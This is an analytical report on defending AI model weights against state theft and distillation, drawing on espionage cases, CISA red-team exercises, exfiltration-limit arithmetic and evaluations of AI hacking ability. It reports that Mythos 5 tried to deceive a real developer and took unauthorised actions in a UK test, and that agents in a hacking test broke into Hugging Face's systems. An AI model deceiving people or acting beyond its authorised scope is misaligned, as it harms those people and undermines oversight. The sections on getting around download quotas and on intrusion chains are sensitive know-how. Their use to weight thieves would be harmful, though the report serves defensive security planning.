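Companies legitimately distill their own models. DeepSeek used distillation to pass the reasoning abilities of its R1 model to smaller ones that cost less to run. The Cipher Brief also mentions a claim that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT, but gives no evidence for it. In September 2026 the US government issued a cybersecurity advisory about "malicious distillation" by China-based AI companies against American ones, which Lotz cites as an example of the foreign cyber threats facing the American industry. The advisory is about companies, which have their own commercial reasons to copy a better model, so further evidence would be needed to show that the Chinese state ordered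 them to.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, without stealing the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, often fewer of them and in a different arrangement. It learns only from the answers collected, so it may not gain an ability that none of the questions tested. The teacher's safeguards still apply, so answers they block are hard to collect. The teacher's developer can also close the accounts being used once it notices them. A customer can't distil a model that the company has never released, but a thief might be able to steal its weights.

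The defences against weight theft and distillation barely overlap. For two terabytes of weights, RAND's yearly output limit at SL4 would be about 100 gigabytes. A billion tokens of answers is only about four gigabytes of plain text, so a large distillation campaign could fit inside that limit many times over. Based on RAND's estimate of 2024 running costs, generating a billion tokens would cost less than $5,000 in computing, though a customer pays whatever the developer charges.

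To stop distillation, a company has to recognise when hundreds of accounts under different names are sending the questions a training team would ask. Machine-learning engineers know what those questions look like, and fraud investigators know how to link accounts. Former operators could help because they know how attackers hide behind rented servers and false names, but so could people with years of experience investigating credit-card fraud.

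Distillation can also follow a theft. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese developers could steal an unreleased model and distil it into smaller ones, which would need fewer of the chips restricted by American export controls. A thief with the weights could query the model without being refused, charged or banned, and could train on the full list of probabilities the stolen model gives to every possible next token. A company that is good at blocking distillation therefore still has to worry about theft.

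### Whether a state has stolen model weights

None of these cases shows a state taking the weights of a closed model. In the OpenAI recorder case, the company said it had no sign that this had happened. In the others, the attackers took design details, trade secrets or users' information, or the sources do not say that they got anything. The leaks that RAND counted by 2024 ended with weights publicly visible on the open internet.

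A state that stole model weights would probably keep its copy private, since publicity would only help the company improve its defences. The company might not know about the theft, just as the SolarWinds and Vault 7 intrusions went unnoticed for roughly a year. OpenAI qualified its statement about weights with the opening words "At this time".

A company that knows it was breached may have reasons not to disclose it. Investigators may ask it to wait while they watch the intruder, and an announcement would alarm its customers and investors. Outsiders also can't easily spot stolen weights. If a Chinese model suddenly answers like an American one, its developers may have distilled the American model, stolen something from the company that made it, or caught up on their own.

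The lack of public reports is still some evidence against theft. If a rival country with much weaker models had been running an American company's best model for a year, its own models or its hacking might have improved in ways that someone would notice and talk about. This evidence weakens as the gap between the two countries' models narrows. It also doesn't rule out a recent theft, or the theft of one model for a few narrow uses.

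### Which skills would have helped

Taken at face value, the public cases suggest that counterintelligence would help most, followed by engineering. Most cases involve employees, applicants or people close to staff, and the person best able to stop them was someone who checks identities, links odd reports or persuades colleagues to speak up. Attack experience would have been the main missing skill in only one group of cases, the Chinese operations through Microsoft and the telecoms companies, and engineers would still have had to build the remedy.

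But the sample is skewed towards people who make mistakes, such as running red lights or leaving recorders in unattended bags, because they get caught and their cases reach court. A team that uses an unknown flaw to enter through a supplier may never appear in any record, and a former operator would help most against that kind of attacker. So the cases are good evidence that companies need counterintelligence now, but they don't show that companies can do without people who know how states attack. The table includes cases at companies that don't build leading models because the same methods could work against those that do.

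| Case | Evidence that a state was behind it | What the attacker got | Skill most likely to have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Weak; the complaint does not allege spying | Unclear; no sign that weights were taken | Counterintelligence, with better locks |
| Google employee charged in 2024 | The charge of stealing trade secrets does not settle it | AI trade secrets, according to the charge | Counterintelligence, with limits on what staff can copy |
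| Twitter employees charged in 2019 | Strong; a jury convicted one of acting as a foreign agent | Private information about users | Counterintelligence, with limits on who can open accounts |
| False applicants at Anthropic and Amazon | Suspected North Koreans at Amazon; nobody named at Anthropic | Not stated | Counterintelligence, through identity checks |
| Stalking of Palantir staff, 2026 | Fairly strong, but untested in court | Photographs of screens; other data unclear | Counterintelligence, with encrypted connections |
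| Nvidia affair, 2026 | Weak; no public proof that a spy was involved | No secrets shown to have been passed on | Counterintelligence, if there was anything to stop |
| OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | None in the published account | Details of AI system designs | Engineering |
| Breaches of Microsoft and telecoms companies | Attributed to China | Access to systems that others rely on | Attack experience to foresee the route, engineering to close it |
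| Open-source compromises, 2025 to 2026 | Amazon attributes them to North Korea | Control of trusted software packages | Engineering |
| Distillation by China-based companies | The US advisory concerns companies, not the state | The models' answers, but not their weights | Engineering, with fraud investigation |

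## Do people who attack systems make them safer?

The public cases suggest which skills might have stopped an attack, but nobody can rerun them with different people in charge of the defence. Red-team exercises are closer to an experiment. The attackers have the owner's permission, so afterwards they can tell the defenders what they did, and the owner can fix the weaknesses they used.

An exercise makes a system safer only if the testers find weaknesses that the owner had missed or ignored, and the owner then repairs them. There is plenty of published evidence that testers break in and some that owners make repairs, but almost none on whether testers who have hacked for a state do better than those who haven't.

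### How an exercise runs

Testers in an ordinary security test look for as many flaws as possible, while those in a threat-led exercise imitate a particular kind of attacker with a specific goal. For an AI company, that might be a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights of an unreleased model.

Only a few people inside the organisation know about the exercise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian government networks, calls these people trusted agents. They agree on the targets with the testers and keep the exercise secret, because security staff who knew about it might watch more closely than usual. Defenders who find something suspicious can ask whether it belongs to a test, so they don't mistake a real intruder for a tester.

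| Step | What happens | Does it need a former operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Analysts choose a likely attacker and collect its known methods | Not for published methods; one may know which reports are out of date |
| Goals | The company and the testers agree on targets, limits and a time to stop | No; engineers know best where the weights are |
| Covert attack | The testers break in, move through the network and try to reach the target | Useful, especially against strong defences |
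| Detection | The defenders notice the attack, or fail to | No |
| Joint review | Both sides compare their records of what happened | It needs the people who carried out the attack, whoever they are |
| Repair | Staff close the routes the testers used, and similar ones | No; it needs engineers, and managers who give them time |
| Retest | Testers repeat the attack and try variations on it | Not to repeat it; useful for inventing variations |

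Most of these steps need other people more than a former operator. Software can do some of the retesting. For SL4, RAND recommends putting a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the weights are not as isolated as the company thought. RAND also recommends having people start at the server that holds the weights and look for creative ways to get data out, which is much closer to an operator's old job.

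### Five months inside a federal agency

The most detailed public example is an exercise that began in early 2023, when CISA's testers attacked a large federal agency without warning. The exercise lasted about eight months, including five months of covert attack. CISA (2024) describes almost every step but doesn't name the agency.

The testers first scanned the agency's public systems and found a web server with a known flaw in its Oracle software. The flaw let anyone run programs on a machine behind the server without logging in, and the agency had not installed the available fix for three months. On that machine, the testers found an old backup file containing a scrambled password for a powerful account, which they worked out by trying a list of common passwords. Many other servers had the same accounts, so the password let the testers move through much of that part of the network.

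They could not get from there into the agency's Windows computers, so they emailed employees who dealt with the public. One employee opened a malicious file. From that person's computer, the testers searched shared folders and found a list of usernames and passwords that a former employee had left behind. Two of the accounts had wide powers over the network, and nobody had changed their passwords for more than eight years.

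The testers then took over a computer that administrators used to reach other machines and waited for one of the most senior administrators to log in. They stole that person's session and used it to copy the login credentials for the whole Windows network. They also used the agency's links to other federal organisations to break into a computer at one of them.

After five months, CISA told the agency's security centre about the attack because the centre did not appear to be investigating it. Administrators had spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on their servers while the testers watched, but had not told the security centre. The agency's security software had also caught several of the testers' tools, including the first malicious file, but staff did not always check its alerts.

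A bug in one of the testers' programs made it send 8 gigabytes of traffic in a single afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag this as unusual. At that rate, an attacker could steal a 100-gigabyte file of model weights in about 13 afternoons.

For the next three months, the testers met the agency's technical staff every week. CISA withheld the names of the malicious files and the addresses they contacted, so the staff had to learn to recognise suspicious behaviour instead of searching for known signs. According to CISA, the staff became measurably faster at responding to known techniques and found activity they had previously missed.

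The agency also removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, and changed more than 85 percent of the passwords on such accounts. It rebuilt whole groups of servers and added checks on data leaving the network. This is good evidence that the exercise made the agency safer, but weaker evidence of how much safer, because the eight months did not include a second covert attack and CISA wrote up the exercise together with the agency.

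### The same methods against different defenders

CISA has also tested organisations that run critical infrastructure. In a three-month exercise in 2022, which CISA reported in 2023, the testers attacked a large organisation with sites across the United States. They exchanged friendly emails with some of the seven people they targeted, then invited them to an online meeting whose web page downloaded a malicious file. Two people ran the file, and the testers then gained wide control of the network.

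Next, they tried to get caught by staging 13 events that should have provoked a response, including sending 1 gigabyte of fake sensitive data to an outside computer. Staff didn't react to the transfer, but they did isolate one computer that was collecting a list of the network's users and machines. CISA had considered the organisation's security mature.

In CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the defenders of another organisation did much better. The testers sent emails to 13 people. One person opened the malicious files, but a security control the testers had not known about blocked them. After the testers got in by another route and CISA reported the weakness they had used, the defenders found much of the testers' activity and removed them from all but four machines. The trusted agents eventually asked the defenders to stop interfering so the exercise could continue. Even so, the testers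 had taken over the Windows network within about two weeks of getting in, though they never found a way to the equipment that ran physical processes.

CISA came closest to a controlled experiment in 2026, when it tested two organisations at the same time with nearly identical methods. *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026) describes one as a water utility and the other as part of the government services and facilities sector. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the water utility's staff isolated affected computers within minutes, while the other organisation never noticed the attack. The testers gained full control of both organisations' networks and got into their cloud systems.

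That last result makes the utility's defence look worse than it was. Its staff stopped the first break-in, so the testers switched to an exercise that assumed an intruder was already inside (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). The staff also caught some of the later activity.

The testers used much the same methods at both organisations, so their skill can't explain why only one noticed them. CISA attributes much of the difference to processes, communication and how an organisation arranges its teams. Nobody can say how much each of these mattered, because there were only two organisations and they also differed in many other ways. But the comparison fits what happened at the federal agency, where the people who noticed something odd never told the people whose job was to respond.

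### Weaknesses that nobody fixed

The US military has tested its weapons in a similar way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 of weapons still in development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) found that testers routinely discovered flaws that could stop a weapon from doing its job. They took control with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of bad passwords and unencrypted messages.

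OODA Loop's *GAO Vulnerabilities Plague Entire Generation of U.S. Weapons Systems* (2018) describes two testers who got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another case, testers used a basic technique that needed little expertise. These results suggest that moderately skilled attackers would have found many vulnerabilities, and they don't show that the military needed exceptional ones.

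The repairs were much less impressive. Lawfare's *Summary* describes a team that returned to a weapon system and found its administrators had fixed only one of 20 known flaws. Another team worked undetected for several weeks, even after it deliberately made its activity easier to notice. When testers deliberately crashed one system, its users suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway. Administrators of another system ignored its intrusion warnings because the display always showed red.

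GAO also interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes, who believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. GAO did not choose the nine as a representative sample, and it left out details that would identify particular weapons, so its report does not show how common each problem was. Some programmes may have fixed their flaws before the weapons entered service. Still, the one-in-20 case resembles what Joyce's NSA teams found on their return visits.

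One round of repairs is not enough either, because attackers keep finding ways around them. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, made this point in its 2018 report, which drew on more than 50 assessments and nearly 70 tests of systems. It also warned that demand was straining the supply of people who could plan and run such tests. If experienced testers are scarce, sending them back to demonstrate known flaws wastes their time.

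But a demonstration can persuade managers to act. At the organisation in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the security staff had already reported the weakness that the testers found, and the leadership had made fixing it a low priority. The defenders began to deal with it after the testers proved that an outsider could get in and CISA, a government agency, sent an official notice.

Organizations don't always fix a flaw quickly, even after testers prove it can be exploited. After CISA's testers entered the federal agency and told its trusted agents about the unpatched server, the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix. Meanwhile, someone added working code for the attack to a popular public toolkit, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw. An AI company that hired excellent attackers but took weeks to act on their warnings would be similarly exposed.

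### When testing leaves a new way in

People who attack a system for its owner can also make it less safe. In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the testers got in through an existing web shell, a small program that lets someone control a web server remotely. The organisation's trusted agents thought it was probably left over from an earlier programme that had invited outsiders to look for flaws. The security staff had not known about it, and a real intruder could have used it too.

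This is a failure of supervision more than a reason not to test. The owner can require testers to list everything they install, then check that they removed it. For model weights, the list should include any passwords the testers copied and any data they took as proof. It may also be safer to give them a fake weights file to steal, so that a mistake during the exercise can't lead to the theft of the real weights.

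Testing tools can also help criminals. RAND notes that attackers regularly use Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits for security testers, and that these toolkits let people with very little expertise look for known flaws. CISA's own team also used Cobalt Strike in 2022. Attackers would still have these tools if a company refused to hire testers, so the company gains more by finding out whether the tools work on its own network.

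### Whether a tester's state experience matters

CISA's testers work for a government, but testing a network is a different job from spying on one. CISA's accounts focus on the testers' methods rather than their earlier careers, and those methods were mostly ordinary. CISA says the first phase of the 2023 exercise succeeded with publicly known techniques. The testers used some software they had written or adapted themselves, along with free programs anyone can download.

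The government team that imitated foreign states in the 2022 exercise used free programs including BloodHound, which shows how an attacker could move from one account or computer to another. SpecterOps, a private security firm, maintains BloodHound. This is evidence that some of the useful knowledge is outside intelligence agencies, although agencies may have better tools that they don't share.

There is some evidence that unfamiliar attackers are valuable. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching their own red team, which worked in particular ways. CISA's team brought different tools and habits, and got past nearly all of the detection rules. After the defenders identified one of the CISA team's programs, they wrote rules that found several similar programs but none from the team's other six families of tools.

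An outsider without state experience could also have brought new habits, so the result doesn't show that the company should prefer a former operator. A company could get some of the same benefit by changing its testers every year or two. CISA's team also had months to work, and the advisory doesn't separate the benefit of time from the benefit of skill.

Former operators might make more difference where the testers got stuck. In 2022, a request for a second login code kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team ran out of time before it could try to bypass the request or finish its plan for entering another system. At the federal agency, an account management system blocked some common ways of using stolen passwords, although the team found others. Someone with years of practice against strong defences might have got further or realised sooner that a route was hopeless.

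GAO reported that some weapons had never been tested and that the rest had not been tested against the full range of threats, so the known flaws were probably a small part of the total. Testers who can get in with a bad password also have no reason to try anything harder, so their success with simple methods doesn't show what an intelligence agency could do to a company that had fixed its passwords.

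A fairer test would give two teams the same access, time and budget, with former operators on only one of them. The company would record how many serious weaknesses each team found, and how many of those the other team missed. It would need to repeat this with several pairs of teams, because one brilliant tester could decide the result of a single trial. None of the exercises described here did anything like this, so the case for paying extra for state experience rests on judgement. That case is strongest when ordinary testers have stopped finding ways in.

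### Who tests the AI companies

OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* names SpecterOps as a partner that runs realistic simulated attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure. In April 2026 the firm joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders access to models with advanced hacking abilities. SpecterOps (2026) says it has worked with red teams and defenders at some of the world's largest companies and government agencies, including OpenAI. OpenAI is therefore both a client of SpecterOps and a supplier of its tools, which is one reason rules on testers' independence matter.

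Many of the people who built the firm came from a community that specialized in attacks using PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows. SpecterOps (2026) traces its approach to tools such as PowerView and to the research, talks and training that developed around them. Some members of that community may also have worked for governments, but they publicly shared much of what they knew. Their history suggests that someone can become highly skilled at attacking large networks without relying on classified knowledge.

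The firm's method also lets a company measure its progress on repairs. The firm maps the routes by which an attacker could reach an important target by combining small permissions that don't look very dangerous alone. For example, a junior employee might be able to reset the password of an account that controls a server where an administrator logs in. The firm looks for points that many routes share, because closing one removes many routes at once. It suggests that boards ask how many dangerous routes the company has removed.

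Counting the mapped attack routes a company has removed is more useful than counting the flaws testers found, since finding flaws doesn't by itself protect anything. But a company could remove hundreds of mapped routes and still be exposed through one the map leaves out, such as a bribed engineer or a compromised chip. The number of routes removed is useful for checking progress within one network, but much less useful for comparing companies.

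Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is more closely connected to the question of weights. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes. That is evidence of relevant expertise, but not of a career as a state hacker. It also means that Lahav runs a firm in this market after helping to write the benchmark, which calls for elite outside testers.

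OpenAI also lets government bodies test its products. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own update. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse, with weekly contact and access to non-public tools. OpenAI says these arrangements have improved its security.

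One business day is much faster than the federal agency's two weeks, and it shows that an AI company can act quickly on an outside tester's findings. But the flaws were in a product, where a fix may mean changing only one piece of software. Keeping weights from a state may mean replacing hardware or taking access away from hundreds of researchers. Regular testing also doesn't find everything, as the small Indian firm's break-in at OpenAI showed.

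### How a thief would read a download limit

Thinking like an attacker can improve security without anyone breaking into anything. For example, RAND suggests for SL3 that researchers could run any program they liked on a secure server that holds the weights, but each could take out only 1 gigabyte (GB) of results a month. The company would also cap the number of accounts at, say, 50.

Suppose the model takes up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 GB. Fifty accounts can together take out 50 GB a month, so a thief who controlled all of them would need 20 months to copy it. A defender might find that reassuring, because the company would have that long to notice the theft, and the model might be out of date by the end.

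A thief would ask how much of the file is worth stealing. If *S* is the model's size, *f* the fraction the thief needs, *n* the number of accounts the thief controls and *q* each account's monthly quota, the theft takes *fS* / *nq* months. The first calculation used *f* = 1, but RAND gives two reasons why *f* may be much smaller.

A thief might not need to copy the whole file of weights, for two reasons. First, a model can work fairly well with less precise weights. If the company stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could copy a 4-bit version, a quarter of the size. Second, many large models consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which are used for any one piece of text. RAND thinks stealing perhaps 25 percent of such a model might still give a thief dangerous abilities. If both savings worked fully together, the thief would need only a sixteenth of the original file. RAND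 advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the full size, and preferably to assume less.

| What the thief needs from a 1,000 GB model | Amount | With 50 accounts | With 5 accounts | With 1 account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1,000 GB | 20 months | Nearly 17 years | 83 years |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 5 months | Just over 4 years | Nearly 21 years |
| A tenth of the size, as RAND advises assuming | 100 GB | 2 months | 20 months | Just over 8 years |
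| A 4-bit copy of a quarter of the model | 62.5 GB | Under 6 weeks | About a year | Just over 5 years |

The smaller copies may perform worse, and a thief might have trouble choosing which quarter to take. But two months is a much safer planning assumption than 20 for a company that wants to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

If the quota resets on the first of each month and nothing limits the speed, a thief with all 50 accounts could take 50 GB on the last day of January and another 50 GB on the first day of February. The theft would then take two days instead of the expected two months. The company can prevent this by limiting each hour's output as well as each month's.

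RAND's other examples for the same kind of server are far stricter. One limits total output to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which is 10 GB for this model. The 50 accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60 percent. To stay under the limit, each account could take out only about 17 MB a month. RAND also describes a server that releases 400 KB an hour, and at that speed even the 100 GB copy would take more than 28 years to extract. A company that picked the wrong example from the same page could end up with much weaker protection than it expected.

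A smaller quota might hinder researchers less than it seems. RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits a second, so reading 1 GB would take two and a half years without a break. Researchers also need to move some data that nobody reads, such as measurements for another program to analyse. The company could let them do more of that analysis on the secure server and take out only the results.

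A limit on volume gives defenders time, but someone still has to check what is leaving. Even at SL5, RAND would let up to 50 GB a month leave the isolated network, the same amount as the 50 accounts together. But transfers should be rare, and several people must review and approve each one.

An engineer who is used to asking how a rule could fail could do this just as well as a former operator, because it requires no secret knowledge. Machine-learning researchers have published work on 4-bit models, RAND recommends the tenfold discount, and the rest is simple arithmetic.

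The difficulty of taking over 50 accounts is harder to judge without testing. At the federal agency, CISA's testers copied the credentials for the whole Windows network in one step. If researchers' accounts all depend on a system like that, taking over 50 may be hardly more difficult than taking over one. RAND recommends that each researcher confirm sensitive actions with a physical security key, which should make a stolen password much less useful. The company can find out whether that works by asking a red team to take over two of the accounts and see whether anyone notices.

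## How much human attack skill is worth when AI can hack

AI models can now break into test networks by themselves, often for less than $200 an attempt, so a company no longer needs people to test whether someone could take over its researchers' accounts. The case for hiring former operators depends on attack skill being scarce, and some of that skill stopped being scarce in 2026.

An operator's job includes finding flaws in software, writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), choosing a path through a network and staying hidden. Some operators also recruit people, get into buildings, or judge what a rival state would risk. AI models have improved at these tasks at very different rates.

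### Finding flaws and writing exploits

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic promised them and more than 40 other organisations up to $100 million in free use to find and fix flaws in important software.

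*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search method. Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the model to find a security flaw. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then each take a file, starting with the most likely. Each copy reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and writes a report with a working demonstration. Another copy then judges whether the flaw is real and important.

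About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let outsiders crash machines. A single zero-day can sell for far more than that, although buyers pay the most for reliable ways to break in rather than crashes.

The jump in exploit writing was larger. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

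*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also took control of a browser tab through 21 of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For one of the 21, it carried out a plan that a human expert had considered and dismissed as too complex.

Anthropic sells these models, so an outside review is useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Its conclusions about finding flaws were less certain. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations in May were 262 percent above the 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked code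 library that other AI tools had already scanned.

That doubt matters for ranking the models but has little effect on how much former operators are worth, because if older models were already good at finding flaws, the skill stopped being scarce even earlier. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, a company should have top experts who hunt for zero-days, but an AI company's own models can now do much of that work.

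### Choosing a path through a network

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

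The Last Ones was weakly defended, and its designers had left a route for the model to find. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no planted route, with help from SpecterOps, which also tests OpenAI's defences. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models got through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

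The models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools rather than only repeating known techniques, something the institute had not seen before on its ranges. This is close to the judgement that advocates of former operators say comes only from practice. Sabin (2026) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity* that, as recently as April, OpenAI had found its GPT-5.5 model weak at deciding which bugs were worth pursuing.

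Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of its test. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models some access to internal systems from the start, but no passwords. This is a realistic starting point for stealing model weights, because a supplier or a bribed employee could provide the same access. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, but a company testing itself with its own model could do the same, and a thief with stolen weights could remove the safeguards through further training.

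It is less clear how models would do against the best defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". The two companies probably mean different things by "hardened". A network that met RAND's SL5 would be harder still to break into, and a physical cap on outgoing data would slow a model as much as it would slow a person.

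### Staying hidden

Models have improved much less at avoiding detection. In Irregular's smaller tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It succeeded at evading detection 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the older model.

We can learn little about stealth from the simulated networks. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, and on The Last Ones a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Stealth matters a lot to an attacker who needs several tries. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders notice a failed attempt with probability *d* and then shut the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of getting in before being shut out is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

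Mythos Preview's first success rate on The Last Ones gives a *p* of 0.3. If nobody is watching, *d* is zero and the attacker eventually gets in. If defenders notice half of the failures, the attacker's chance of getting in falls to 46 percent, and if they notice nine in ten, it falls to 32 percent. The formula favors the attacker because it assumes that nobody notices a successful attempt. A model that succeeds every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, doesn't need to retry, but its median attack still gave defenders 15 hours to notice it.

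A company that attacks its own network can fail as often as it likes, but a spy who fails may lose months of work. Being able to make many attempts with little effort should therefore help the company more, unless the spy can rehearse on a copy of that network.

### Recruiting people, entering buildings and judging rivals

There is very little evidence about how well AI can handle the parts of an attack that involve manipulating people or getting into buildings. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software developer during a UK test in July 2026. This suggests that a model may try to manipulate someone to finish a task. But recruiting an engineer can take months of meetings and favours, and none of these tests measured anything like that. Models also can't carry a recorder into a conference room,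 though they could help someone plan to do it.

Judging a rival means knowing what its government wants, which methods it would save for a better target and what would make it call off an operation. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, gave an example in April when he said that fear of American retaliation would probably stop hackers from cutting off electricity. AI models are hard to test on such questions because states seldom reveal the answers, and nobody has publicly tested former operators on them either. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), so knowledge of those goals should keep its value.

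| Part of the job | Can AI do it cheaply now? | What a former operator may still add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Yes, in most software | Knowing which kinds of flaw states look for |
| Writing exploits | Yes, though not against the hardest targets | Help with those targets |
| Choosing a path | Yes, in small test networks | Routes through suppliers, staff and buildings |
| Staying hidden | Partly; about half of one set of tests | Practice against people who were watching |
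| Recruiting people | No good evidence | Experience, if the operator worked with human spies |
| Entering buildings | No evidence | Experience, if the operator did this work |
| Judging what a rival would risk | No evidence | First-hand knowledge of how at least one state decides |

Many state hackers have never recruited a spy or picked a lock, so a company that wants those skills may need a different kind of former intelligence officer.

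### AI in real attacks

The most dramatic claim about a real network is Senator Warner's second-hand, unconfirmed remark about Mythos breaking into classified systems. It may be true, but it is too vague to show how AI compares with a skilled team, because it leaves out which systems were involved, whether anyone was defending them and what access the model had at the start. In Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, makes a similar objection to a different claim, that AI agents could soon take over the whole internet. He calls it "not a credible warning" because it does not explain how the attack would work or escape the police.

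The attacks investigators have seen look more ordinary. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that on 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used red-team software and cheap models, and exploited no new weaknesses. State-level actors have also begun using AI for partly automated attacks, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as described in foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*.

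This fits Joyce's view that attackers seldom need anything rare. AI lets them try old weaknesses in more places, so companies have less time to install updates, but they don't need a former operator to install them faster.

### Whether companies need fewer former operators

AI most clearly weakens the case for former operators by letting a company attack its own systems. The AI Security Institute ran several leading models against a copy of its own cloud systems, and every model found something worth fixing. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, told the programme that such models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Even if that is exaggerated, a company can now run weekly the tests it used to run once a year.

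Models can also find some of the flaws that former operators have agreed to keep secret. If a model finds one by reading the code, the company can fix it without learning which agencies knew about it. This works for flaws in software that the company can test, but less well for a secret way of reading a chip's radio signals, which requires equipment and a laboratory.

Others think cheap automated attacks make experienced people more necessary, because someone has to direct the attacks. Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that is meant to withstand quantum computers, is a good test of this. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK in about 60 hours, for about $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher. The NSA later asked the labs to pause this kind of research.

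In Anthropic's cryptography work, which also included an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, the model needed some pushing to attempt hard problems. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt containing the complaint that models "think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". But according to The Hacker News (2026), the researcher who guided the HAWK attack was not a specialist in the mathematics behind it. A model may need someone to insist on an ambitious goal, but that person doesn't have to be an expert in the target. Breaking a published scheme is easier to direct than a spying operation, though, because anyone can check whether the attack works.

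Automated attackers also need supervision for safety. OpenAI says agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In the UK test where Mythos 5 tried to deceive a developer, investigators found 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. A company that lets a model attack the network holding its weights has to keep the model from copying those weights somewhere unsafe. Engineers can do most of this by isolating the test and giving the model fake weights to steal.

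Sorting the results is harder. By April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Models can do some of the sorting, since security contractors who checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating 89 percent of the time. But these ratings describe how dangerous a flaw is in general. A company also has to predict which combination of flaws, suppliers and employees a foreign intelligence service would use to reach its weights, and a former operator may judge that better than an engineer.

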